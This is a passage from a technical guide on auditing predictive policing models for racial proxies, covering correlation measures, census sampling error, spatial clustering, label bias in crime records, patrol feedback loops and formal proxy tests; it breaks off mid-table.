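The correlation between poverty and population density depends on the geographic unit used. In a sample from Washington State, *Comparing a single-stage geocoding method to a multi-stage geocoding method* reports a correlation of −0.66 across counties, 0.16 across tracts and 0.21 across block groups. An auditor using this sample would find similar correlations with tracts or block groups, but one of the opposite sign with counties.

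Medians are hard to combine. If one block group has a median income of $40,000 and its neighbour has $100,000, the median for the two together could be almost anything in between. An auditor can combine percentages exactly by weighting them by population. But if the auditor averages the two medians for a grid cell on the boundary, the result may not describe any real group of households. Dollar amounts are also skewed, and the few very rich areas far above the rest can strongly influence Pearson's correlation.

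The safest course is to test the values the model receives after all processing, and to test each form of a variable separately, because a result for the poverty rate doesn't carry over to poverty density.

### The statistic

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so the auditor first replaces each variable's lowest value with 1, the next with 2 and so on. Spearman's correlation equals 1 if one variable always rises as the other rises, and −1 if it always falls as the other rises, even when the points follow a curve.

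Suppose five areas have median incomes of $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $250,000, and Black shares of 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Pearson's correlation is −0.71, because the very rich area lies far from any straight line through the others. Spearman's correlation, which compares only ranks, is −1. Decision trees only test whether a value is above or below some point, so they use only the order of the incomes, not the distances between them. That is a good reason to use Spearman's correlation for a tree-based crime model, as Einarsson and colleagues did.

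Rank correlation works badly where few areas have many Black residents. In a hypothetical city of 100 block groups, 10 are about 80% Black and 35% poor. The other 90 are less than 3% Black, with poverty rates that range from 5% to 15% and are unrelated to race. Pearson's correlation is about 0.94, but Spearman's is only about 0.27, because ranking gives the small differences among the 90 areas as much weight as the gap between them and the other 10. A cutoff of 0.5 on Spearman's correlation would therefore allow poverty to be used, even though high poverty identifies every Black neighbourhood in the city. Both statistics are easy to calculate, and when they differ substantially, a scatter plot usually shows why.

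Income usually falls as the Black share of the population rises, so a screening rule that looks for correlations above 0.5 will miss a correlation of −0.7 unless it uses the absolute value. Once a feature has failed the screen, the sign of its correlation shows whether high or low values mark Black areas. An auditor can then tell whether the model's scores would have to rise or fall with the feature for those areas to score higher.

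Neither statistic can detect a relationship that changes direction. Suppose 25 of a city's 100 block groups are mostly white, 50 are mixed and 25 are mostly Black. The mostly white ones are downtown towers full of renters, the mixed ones are suburbs of homeowners, and the mostly Black ones also have many renters. Both statistics give a correlation of 0 between renting and the Black share, even though renting perfectly separates the mixed block groups from the rest.

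Mutual information picks up such patterns. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;R) = \sum_{x,r} p(x,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,r)}{p(x)\,p(r)}$$

Here $p(x,r)$ is the share of areas with both feature value $x$ and race group $r$, and $p(x)$ and $p(r)$ are the shares with each value alone. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the example, identifying an area's race group takes 1.5 bits on average, and knowing its renting level provides 1 bit. The other 0.5 bits reflect uncertainty about whether a block group with many renters is Black or white.

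Mutual information is never negative, so chance patterns push it upwards. If an auditor sorts 200 block groups into ten bands by renting and ten by race, the mutual information will be roughly 0.3 bits even if renting and race are unrelated. The usual remedy is to shuffle the race figures among the block groups many times, recalculate each time, and subtract the average of the shuffled results from the original figure.

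A single citywide number can also hide differences between districts. In the railway city, the correlation was 0.32 across all block groups but almost exactly 1 on each side of the line. *Assessing Disparity Using Measures of Racial and Educational Isolation* proposes a measure of local correlation for cases like this, which maps how the relationship between two variables changes from place to place. A simpler check is to repeat the calculation within each police district.

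### Predicting race from all features together

A crime model with 150 features uses them together, so features that are each weakly related to race can identify it in combination. In the railway city, poverty alone accounts for 10% of the variation in the Black share, and the side of the railway accounts for 5%. Together they account for 99%, because on each side of the railway the Black share can be predicted almost exactly from poverty. A correlation threshold of 0.5 would have flagged neither feature, since their correlations with the Black share are 0.32 and 0.22. Real patrol models may well contain something equivalent to the side of the railway, since ResourceRouter's features include each cell's row and column on the map.

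Weak correlations can also simply add up. When features are uncorrelated with one another, the share of the variation in race that they jointly explain in a linear model is

$$R^2 = r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_k^2$$

Ten features that each have a correlation of 0.3 with race, and none with each other, would together explain 90% of the variation in race, a combined correlation of 0.95. Census features overlap a good deal, so their combined correlation is smaller. For example, two uncorrelated features at 0.4 have a combined correlation of 0.57, but if their correlation with each other is 0.8, it falls to 0.42.

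To measure how closely the features together track race, an auditor trains a second model on the same features to predict the race measure instead of crime, then checks how well it does in areas left out of the training. It makes sense to use the same type of model as the crime model, because it can find the same kinds of curved relationships and combinations of features.

The test areas have to be whole block groups or, better, whole districts. If cells from one block group appear in both the training and test data, the model can identify the block group by its median income and repeat the Black share it has already stored. Its score will then be close to perfect but mean very little. Holding out whole districts also limits how much the model can rely on map coordinates.

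Even when done properly, this test will often give a high score in a segregated city, because location alone predicts race fairly well there. Comparing runs is therefore more informative than any single score. If the second model explains 60% of the variation with all the features and 55% without the census ones, then the census features add little to the information that the crime history, coordinates and distances already provide. The choice of areas also affects the results. *Spatial Fairness* (2024), a review of research on fairness and location, cites evidence that the areal unit problem is often much more severe, and less predictable, in analyses of many variables than in analyses of one or two. The test can't show whether the crime model uses the information about race.

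### Sampling error in the census figures

The calculations so far treat census figures as exact, but they are survey estimates. Spielman and Folch (2015) report in *Reducing Uncertainty in the American Community Survey through Data-Driven Regionalization* that the ACS collected an average of only 11 completed surveys per block group in 2012, or about 55 over five years at that rate. Tracts averaged 135 surveys over the five years from 2007 to 2011. In about half of all tracts, the margin of error for the number of people in poverty was at least 50% of the estimate. One tract in Brooklyn had an estimated 169 poor children under five, with a margin of error of 174.

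Newer figures aren't necessarily better. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) notes that the five-year estimates that include 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the survey, have even wider margins of error.

Random error in either variable tends to weaken the correlation between them, because part of what the auditor is comparing is noise. If the errors are independent, the standard formula is

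$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\lambda_x\lambda_y}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error}}{\text{observed variance}}$$

The reliability $\lambda$ is the share of the observed variation that is real. The Census Bureau publishes a margin of error with each estimate, and dividing the margin by 1.645 gives the standard error.

Suppose observed poverty rates have a standard deviation of 12 points across block groups, and the Black share has a standard deviation of 25 points. Both typically have margins of error of about 13 points, which correspond to standard errors of about 8. The reliability is $1 - 64/144 = 0.56$ for poverty and $1 - 64/625 = 0.90$ for the Black share. A true correlation of 0.65 would then be measured as about 0.46, so poverty would fall below a threshold of 0.5 because the survey is small.

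Dividing 0.46 by $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.90}$ recovers the 0.65, which describes the relationship between poverty and race in the city. An auditor may not want the full correction, because the crime model receives the noisy poverty estimate rather than the true rate, and the noise limits how much the model can learn about race from that estimate. To measure how closely the feature in the model tracks the true Black share, the auditor should correct only for error in the race measure, which gives 0.48.

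The formula also assumes that errors in the two variables are unrelated, which is doubtful when both are estimated from the same 55 households. If the sample in a block group includes too many poor Black families, both estimates will be too high, and such errors can strengthen the observed correlation. Taking the race measure from the 2020 census, which tried to count everyone, avoids this problem.

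Census counts contain a little error because the Bureau adds random noise to protect people's privacy and then adjusts the results to make them consistent. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, found that these errors were generally no larger than other census errors, such as undercounting. They were larger for Hispanic and multiracial counts, and could be substantial in areas with few residents. The main drawback of using the census to measure the Black share of a typical block group is probably that the data are old.

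Uneven ACS error is harder to correct. Donegan, Chun and Griffith (2021), in *Modeling Community Health with Areal Data*, examined three ACS variables across US counties and the tracts of Milwaukee County. Estimates were mostly more reliable for affluent and majority-white areas than for poor areas and Black or Hispanic areas. A single citywide average of reliability therefore overstates data quality in the neighbourhoods most important to the audit.

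More elaborate remedies use the margin of error for each area. The simplest is simulation, which *Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index* (2026) applies to a federal index built from ACS data. For a correlation, the auditor would replace every estimate with a random draw from a bell curve centered on it, with the published standard error as its standard deviation, and recalculate. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the correlation could vary. However, each draw adds noise to figures that are already noisy, so the simulated correlations will mostly be too low. A method called simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, uses this effect to correct the correlation. The auditor adds increasing amounts of noise, plots how fast the correlation falls, and extends the curve backwards to estimate its value with no noise.

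The simple division is exact only when relationships are linear. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a paper from an unrelated field, names SIMEX as a more rigorous alternative. In its tests, measurement error weakened the estimated effects by 12% to 19%.

Another option is to merge areas until the estimates become reliable. Spielman and Folch published free software that joins similar neighbouring tracts, but only as many as needed to reach a chosen level of precision. They warn that careless merging can join a rich area to a poor one and create a middle-income district that doesn't exist. Merging also brings back the scale effect, so a correlation may rise both because the data are better and because the areas are larger, and the auditor won't know how much each contributes.

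Donegan and colleagues instead use a statistical model that adjusts unreliable estimates towards the values of neighbouring areas. When they tried the simpler method of adjusting estimates of health insurance coverage towards the average for all of Milwaukee County, the adjustments went in the same direction throughout the majority-Black and Hispanic inner-city tracts. Correcting data this way before an audit would introduce a racial pattern.

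### Spatial clustering and false certainty

Neighbouring areas tend to resemble each other, a pattern that statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. It means that 400 block groups contain less evidence than 400 independent observations would. For areas in a line, each resembling its neighbours, a common approximation is

$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}$$

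where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations between adjacent areas for each variable. If both are 0.8, then 400 block groups are worth about 88 independent ones. An observed correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.52 by the ordinary formula, but about 0.27 to 0.60 after the adjustment. On a real map, where areas have neighbours in every direction, the loss can be greater.

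Splitting the data by grid cell and shift makes the false certainty much worse. In a year of training data, every census figure appears thousands of times. The copies add no new information about the city, but statistical software that treats the rows as independent will report a near-zero margin of error for any correlation.

The adjustment depends on the quality of the census figures. Donegan and colleagues point out that random survey error makes neighbouring areas look less alike than they are. An auditor who estimates $\rho$ from ACS data will therefore tend to get too low a value, and so an effective sample size that is still too large.

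Resampling whole districts is a practical remedy. The auditor divides the city into perhaps 20 or 30 compact districts, then draws the same number at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation. The auditor repeats the draw and the calculation a thousand times. Each district stays in one piece, so the results reflect most of the clustering. The shuffling test for mutual information needs a similar change, because moving individual block groups at random destroys the clustering and makes chance patterns look rarer than they are.

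Two variables that both change gradually across a city will often be correlated by accident. Einarsson and colleagues found a correlation above 0.5 between the non-white share and the slope of the ground, which was a variable in a model of gunfire. This is weak evidence of any general link between race and slope, and with a proper confidence interval the correlation might not be distinguishable from chance. But if the non-white neighbourhoods of that city really are on steeper ground, a crime model can use slope to pick them out, even if the correlation is accidental.

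## Finding out why the model relies on the variable

Even a strong correlation between poverty and race doesn't explain why poverty predicts recorded crime. There are three main explanations, which also apply to renting and income.

Poverty may go with conditions that produce crime, such as unemployment or empty buildings. It may also affect how much crime is recorded, whatever the residents' race. For example, police may patrol poor districts more heavily, and tenants without insurance have less reason to report a burglary. Or race may affect how much crime is recorded, in which case poverty predicts recorded crime only because poor areas are more often Black.

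### Why one correlation fits all three explanations

In each of the three invented cities below, the poorer district has a 40% poverty rate and is 60% Black, and the better-off district has a 20% poverty rate and is 30% Black. The figures are burglaries per 1,000 residents, with the poorer district first.

| City | Actual burglaries | Share on record | Recorded burglaries | Reason for the gap in the records |
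|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 and 32 | 50% and 50% | 32 and 16 | Poverty goes with conditions that lead to burglary |
| B | 48 and 48 | 67% and 33% | 32 and 16 | More burglaries get onto the record in poor areas, whatever the residents' race |
| C | 48 and 48 | 67% and 33% | 32 and 16 | More burglaries get onto the record in Black areas, whatever the residents' income |

A model receives the same features and labels in all three cities, so it uses poverty in the same way in each, and more years of records would not change that. To tell city A from the other two, an auditor needs evidence about burglary from outside police records, such as a survey of victims. To tell B from C, the auditor needs districts that break the usual link between race and poverty, such as poor white districts, which many large cities lack. Police would record most burglaries in a poor white district of city B but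 few in a poor white district of city C.

In real cities, the link between disadvantage and recorded crime probably reflects both offending and policing, in proportions that depend on the crime. A National Academies committee cites victim surveys and homicide statistics that show higher offending rates among Black people for robbery and homicide, and says that income, education, discrimination and neighbourhood conditions probably influence such rates. Neither source depends on whom the police arrest, so some of the link between disadvantage and recorded robbery is probably real. For drug offences, by contrast, the committee notes that if Black and Latino users more often buy on the street and white users more often buy indoors, a police force that concentrates on street sales will produce a racial gap in arrests.

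### How a model without race picks up the effect of race

Suppose recorded crime in an area depends on poverty and on the Black share of residents:

$$C = \alpha + \beta P + \gamma B + \varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is recorded crimes per 1,000 residents, $P$ is the poverty rate in percentage points, $B$ is the Black share in percentage points, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, which is assumed to be unrelated to both. The Black share also tends to rise with poverty:

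$$B = a + \delta P + u$$

The slope $\delta$ is the number of points by which the Black share rises, on average, for each extra point of poverty. The remainder $u$ is uncorrelated with poverty, because a fitted line leaves no linear trend behind. Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$C = (\alpha + \gamma a) + (\beta + \gamma\delta)P + (\gamma u + \varepsilon)$$

A model that receives poverty but not race therefore gives poverty the coefficient $\beta + \gamma\delta$. Statisticians call the extra term $\gamma\delta$ omitted-variable bias.

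Take $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\delta = 1.5$. Among areas with the same Black share, each extra point of poverty goes with 0.5 more recorded crimes per 1,000 residents. Among areas with the same poverty rate, each extra point of Black share goes with 0.2 more. Without race, the coefficient on poverty becomes

$$0.5 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.8$$

and 0.3 of that is carried from race.

Relying on poverty also affects patrols outside Black areas. Suppose areas with 40% poverty are on average 60% Black, and each additional percentage point in the Black share of the population adds 0.2 recorded crimes per 1,000 residents. An area with 40% poverty that is 10% Black then records 10 fewer crimes per 1,000 residents than the model predicts, and one that is 90% Black records 6 more. Both get the same score because their poverty rates are the same. The poor white area gets extra patrols because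 of a pattern in the records of Black areas, while Black areas with little poverty get lower scores than their own records would give them.

How much of the poverty coefficient comes from race depends on more than the correlation between the two. The slope $\delta$ equals that correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the Black share and divided by the standard deviation of poverty. If those standard deviations are 25 and 12 percentage points, a correlation of 0.72 gives a slope of 1.5. But if race makes no difference to recorded crime once poverty is known, $\gamma$ is 0, and none of the poverty coefficient comes from race, even at a correlation of 0.9.

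An auditor who has the race measure can fit the regression with and without it and subtract one poverty coefficient from the other. Formal proxy tests start from similar comparisons. The difference separates the part that follows race from the part that follows poverty, but not actual crime from label bias. The 0.3 that follows race could come from police recording more crime in Black areas, or from unmeasured harmful conditions that are more common there. The 0.5 that follows poverty could come from actual crime or from heavier recording in poor areas.

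Boosted trees have no coefficients, but they pick up race through poverty in much the same way. At each level of poverty, the trees estimate average recorded crime, and that average reflects the typical Black share at that level. When a model has other features too, $\delta$ becomes the slope of Black share on poverty among areas with similar values of those features. Past crime counts matter most because they come from the same recording process as the labels. If they already contain most of the racial gap in recording, the model will pick up less of that gap through poverty.

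### What arrests, victim reports and calls measure

Missing records don't change how a patrol map ranks areas if the same share is missing in each one, such as half of all burglaries. Label bias arises when the recorded share differs between areas, and it is especially harmful when the errors are correlated with membership of a protected group, as *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) notes. How the recorded share differs depends on the kind of record.

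| Training data | How a record comes about | What can make it uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | An officer identifies a suspect and makes an arrest | Where officers spend their time and whom they choose to arrest |
| Victim reports | A victim reports a crime and the police accept the report | Trust in the police, insurance, the seriousness of the crime, rejected complaints |
| Calls for service | Anyone asks for the police | What callers regard as trouble, repeated calls about one event |

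According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers at the scene report about 6%. These reports enter the data only if the police record them. In an example from Kensington, the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. A low crime count can therefore mean that people did not report crimes or that the police did not record them.

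Reporting also varies by type of crime. In the 2018 US national victim survey, victims said the police knew about 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites these figures in its review of the research. Police data used to model robbery can therefore miss a much smaller share of crimes than data used to model simple assault, even in the same city.

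Evidence is mixed on whether Black neighbourhoods report less crime because residents trust the police less. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues describe, 44% of assaults in which both attacker and victim were Black were reported, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. Another found that victims in disadvantaged neighbourhoods were less likely to report simple assaults, but not robberies or aggravated assaults. In Milwaukee, Matthew Desmond and colleagues found that residents of Black neighbourhoods called the police far less often after news broke that officers had beaten an unarmed Black man. Michael Zoorob disputed that result in 2020, arguing that it depended on an outlier.

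The direction matters because $\gamma$ can be negative. If victims in a city's Black areas report crimes less often, so that $\gamma$ is −0.2 instead of 0.2, the coefficient on poverty falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The model then sends fewer patrols to poor areas than their crime justifies. This is also a racial distortion, but an auditor who looks only for over-policing would miss it.

Calls for service include requests from neighbours and passers-by as well as victims. *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* (Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel, 2021) cites a finding by Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush that residents of all races perceive more disorder as the concentration of minority groups and poverty rises. If people call the police about what they perceive, calls about suspicious persons will correlate with race more strongly than calls about stolen cars.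 Dispatch systems often also log incidents that officers initiate. These entries depend on where officers already were, so an auditor should find out whether the training labels include them.

A useful check is to compare how steeply recorded crime rises with poverty in different kinds of record for the same offence. If arrests for robbery are four times as common in the poorest areas as in the richest, but robbery reports from victims are only twice as common, some of the difference in arrests between these areas probably comes from policing. The comparison can't show that the victim reports are right, since they have gaps too.

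### Where police spend their time

An arrest requires an officer to be there, so arrest records partly reflect where officers go. Few police departments publish that information. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2023) estimated it from anonymised phone locations. They looked for phones that appeared at a police station on at least five days in a month and followed the pattern of a patrol shift, from home to the station, around the city, back to the station and home again. They identified 9,557 likely officers in 21 large American cities between February and November 2017. They then added up the hours these officers spent in each block group, leaving out travel faster than 50 miles an hour.

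Within cities, police spent about 5% more time in a block group for every 10-percentage-point increase in the Black share of its population. When the researchers accounted for population, education, income, the share of households that returned their census forms, and homicides in or near the area, the coefficient on the Black share fell from 0.493 to 0.329, or about 3% more time per 10 points. These factors therefore explained a third of the racial gap in police presence.

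In the same regression, police spent about 4% less time in block groups where median income was $10,000 higher but the other measures, including race, were the same. So poverty and race may each affect what officers are in a position to discover, as in cities B and C. The regression's weakness is that it uses homicides as its measure of crime, and these are well recorded but rare. Some of the extra police hours may have been a response to robberies or calls that the regression left out.

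In six of the cities, Chen and colleagues could match police hours to the locations of arrests. Neighbourhoods with more Black residents had more arrests even after the same adjustments. Extra police hours accounted statistically for about 55% of that gap, and more arrests per hour of police presence accounted for the other 45%. Correcting only for patrol time would therefore leave almost half of the gap in the arrest labels. It is unclear how much of the gap is label bias, since part of each share could reflect differences in crime.

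Cities also differed. In Charlotte, the gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods was large, but socioeconomic differences explained nearly all of it. In Austin, the gap was smaller, but adding race improved the explanation of where police went by 27%. An auditor therefore has more reason to suspect that race itself affects arrest records in a city like Austin.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

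*To predict and serve?* (Kristian Lum and William Isaac, 2016) is the best-known test of how biased records affect a patrol model. Lum and Isaac estimated where drug use occurred in Oakland, California, without relying on police data. They built a synthetic population of the city that matched the census and combined it with a 2011 national health survey that asked people about drug use. They then compared the estimates with police records from 2010.

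Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and mostly followed population. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard as in the rest of the city. Both areas had mostly non-white and low-income residents.

Lum and Isaac next ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and counted how often it would have selected each grid square. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across races. It would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately. Since PredPol uses no census data, the whole pattern came from the crime records. In a model that also had a poverty feature, poverty would have been a good predictor of drug arrests in Oakland,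 even though it hardly predicted drug use there. Because the two areas were poor and mostly non-white, the study can't show whether the police concentrated on poverty or on race.

PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crimes. A company representative told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that officers could enforce drug laws selectively. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the research organisation behind the study, replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest and were much like the data PredPol used. Both points are fair. The study shows what the algorithm does with badly skewed records, and drug crime is an unusually bad case because it seldom has a victim who calls the police. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not examine predictions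 that police actually used.

### How patrols can feed back into the records

Lum and Isaac also tested what would happen if patrols discovered crime that would otherwise go unrecorded. Each day they added 20% to the recorded crimes in the squares the algorithm had selected, then trained it on the enlarged records. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted squares kept growing. In this feedback loop, officers go where crime is predicted and find crime there, and their reports raise the next prediction.

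*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The mix of colours is the system's current estimate of where crime happens.

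If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so the mix doesn't show that the areas are equal. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. The two colours grow like savings accounts paying 10% and 11% interest, where the small difference compounds until nearly all the money is in the second account.

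Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 20% and the system weights residents' reports and officers' discoveries equally, it sends 73% of patrols to the higher-crime area, according to Ensign and colleagues' equation. That area has 67% of the crime, so the system still over-patrols it, but by much less than when it uses discoveries alone.

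The researchers also used Lum and Isaac's estimates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. The area with more estimated drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols sent to the two areas. When the simulated system used only incidents discovered by patrols, it moved towards sending that area 100% of them.

The researchers proposed a correction that can be applied to any model's inputs. If police go to an area 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, which cancels out the effect of more frequent patrols. In simulations, the corrected system eventually divided patrols roughly in line with true crime rates. The correction assumes that residents' reports, and officers' discoveries when they are present, follow the true crime rate. The researchers acknowledge that reporting is uneven and that the correction might fail if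 this assumption is false.

The strength of the loop depends on how many labels come from patrols. In a Pittsburgh field experiment that predicted serious violent crime, officers made only four arrests in about 20,000 hot spot patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues. The Pittsburgh researchers chose offences whose reporting depends less than most on police being present (*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, 2020). A runaway loop is therefore unlikely for such crimes, and much more likely for drug possession.

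Patrols may also deter crime, which would lower recorded crime in the places police visit most. Neither the urn nor the Oakland simulation includes this effect. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated Baltimore, also leaves it out and warns that the direction of bias could reverse over longer periods.

A model's reliance on census features can change even if nobody changes its design, because its predictions direct patrols, and those patrols add to the data used to retrain it. If patrols keep adding records in poor areas, recorded crime rises more steeply with poverty each time the model retrains. An auditor can compare how steeply recorded crime rose with poverty before and after a department adopted the software, although a real change in crime could produce the same pattern.

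### Unequal reporting by victims

Software companies often answer concerns about feedback by saying that they train on crimes that victims report. PredPol and Azavea, the developer of HunchLab, both made this argument. Akpinar and colleagues tested it with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, where a survey of about 10,000 people covered all 19 urban districts. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported it.

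The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's population and victim rate, then deleted crimes at random to match its reporting rate. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the data and had it choose 50 one-kilometre cells as hot spots each day for 189 days. They repeated the simulation 50 times. They knew where the true hot spots were because the crimes were artificial. A model trained on all the crimes, including the deleted ones, found about the right number of hot spots in every district.

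The model trained on reported crimes predicted too few hot spots in Usaquén and too many in Kennedy. In Usaquén, where only 13% of victims reported, it predicted on average 20.4% of the true number, compared with 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% reported. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a cell in Kennedy to become a hot spot. The simulation included no arrests or patrols, so unequal reporting alone would be enough to shift patrols from one district to another.

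The errors didn't track wealth. Usaquén, one of the richest districts, had the lowest reporting rate, and Ciudad Bolívar, one of the poorest, was also below average at 17%. The model predicted too many hot spots in districts that ranged from lower to middle class. In a city like this, a poverty feature would be only weakly correlated with reporting rates, so removing it would do little to correct the predictions. The survey had no information on race, and reporting might correlate more strongly with income or race in an American city.

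Knowing the reporting rates helped only partly. When the researchers divided each cell's prediction by its district's reporting rate, most districts got closer to the right number of hot spots, but the hot spots were often in the wrong cells. A single rate for a district doesn't show which streets the unreported crimes came from. American auditors have even less detailed data, because the national victim survey publishes reporting rates for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Surveys also usually record where victims live, while a patrol model needs data on where the crimes happened.

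A newer method looks for unusual reporting without a survey. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar crime records and checks whether each area's reporting profile is consistent with its peers' profiles. An auditor can use this to decide where to look, but the researchers caution that an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime.

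### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed that when labels are biased, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of the records while making its predictions of actual crime worse. This contradicts the reasoning by which developers often add census features, that more information can only help because a model can ignore a useless feature.

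In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the person under heavy policing probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record, and so is likely to commit fewer in future. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests raises the score of the person who is less likely to offend.

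Let $Y$ be the actual outcome, $Y'$ the recorded one, $Z$ the extra feature and $X$ all the other features. Leaving out $Z$ gives predictions of $Y$ that are at least as accurate, measured by average squared error, if

$$\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) = -\,\text{sign}\,\text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

In words, among cases alike on the other features, $Z$ goes up with the record but down with the actual outcome, or the reverse. This version of the result requires the model's prediction to be linear in $Z$. The supplement to the paper's 2024 journal version gives formulas for the arrest example. If neighbourhood affects arrests, behaviour affects arrests and behaviour persists over time, each with a strength of 0.4, then among people with equal past arrests, neighbourhood has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future behaviour.

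The condition depends on bias that varies with the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information never makes predictions worse on average if the records differ from actual crime only by random error unrelated to any feature.

They also tried the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. One model predicted a new arrest from age and past arrests, and a second also used whether the felony arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. In simulations where people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, the model without location was better at ranking people by simulated offending. The model with location did better when they offended sufficiently more. Which model ranked people better therefore depended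 on an assumption that no one can check from arrest data.

A medical example had data on the outcome of interest, patients' medical needs. Hospitals had used predicted spending to choose patients for extra care, although Black patients tended to have lower spending than equally sick white patients. A model with 150 features, including past spending and demographics, identified fewer patients with high medical needs than one with 128 features about current health. The smaller model also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

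Two grid cells may each have ten recorded burglaries from the past year, one in a poor area where police record half of burglaries and one in a richer area where they record a quarter. The poor cell then had about 20 burglaries and the richer one about 40. If recording stays uneven, a poverty feature can raise the poor cell's score even though it has less burglary.

The same algebra gives a broader rule for models that are linear in the feature. Let $g$ be the feature's slope in the records and $b$ its slope in actual crime, both with the other features held constant and with actual crime scaled to the city's average recording rate. A model that includes the feature has a slope error of $g - b$, and one that leaves it out has an error of $b$. When $g$ is positive, leaving the feature out is more accurate if $b$ is less than half of $g$, even if $b$ is also positive.

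In the earlier example, poverty had a slope of 0.8 in the records, so the dividing line is 0.4. Suppose the 0.3 carried from race is entirely label bias. If the remaining 0.5 all reflects actual crime, including poverty makes the predictions more accurate. But if 0.2 of that 0.5 comes from heavier recording in poor areas, the slope in actual crime is 0.3, and the model would predict crime better without poverty.

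## Testing whether a correlated variable acts as a proxy

An area's poverty rate can correlate closely with the Black share of its population without affecting where police patrol, because boosted trees may never split on poverty if past burglaries always reduce the error more. An auditor therefore has to examine the model, or at least its scores, as well as the census figures to find out whether a feature acts as a proxy.

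### Association and influence

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a proxy by two thresholds, one for how closely part of a model tracks race and one for how much that part moves the output. Their definition covers linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

$$\hat{Y} = \beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$$

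They test components of the model rather than single features. A component keeps all, some or none of each term:

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \alpha_2\beta_2X_2 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

The association of a component with the race measure $Z$ is their squared Pearson correlation. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output:

$$\text{Asc}(P,Z) = \frac{\text{Cov}(P,Z)^2}{\text{Var}(P)\,\text{Var}(Z)}, \qquad \text{Infl}(P) = \frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}$$

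The model contains a proxy if any component has an association of at least $\varepsilon$ and an influence of at least $\delta$. Association is the square of correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an association of 0.25.

Variance is a sensible measure of influence. If an auditor replaces each area's value of $P$ with the value from another area chosen at random, and leaves the rest of its score unchanged, the average squared change in the score is twice the variance of $P$. A component that hardly varies therefore can't change the scores much, however closely it tracks race.

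The railway city from earlier shows why single features aren't enough. Suppose a model scores each of the city's eight block groups by adding 0.1 for each percentage point of poverty and subtracting 3 if it is north of the railway.

| Component | Association with the Black share | Influence |
|---|---|---|
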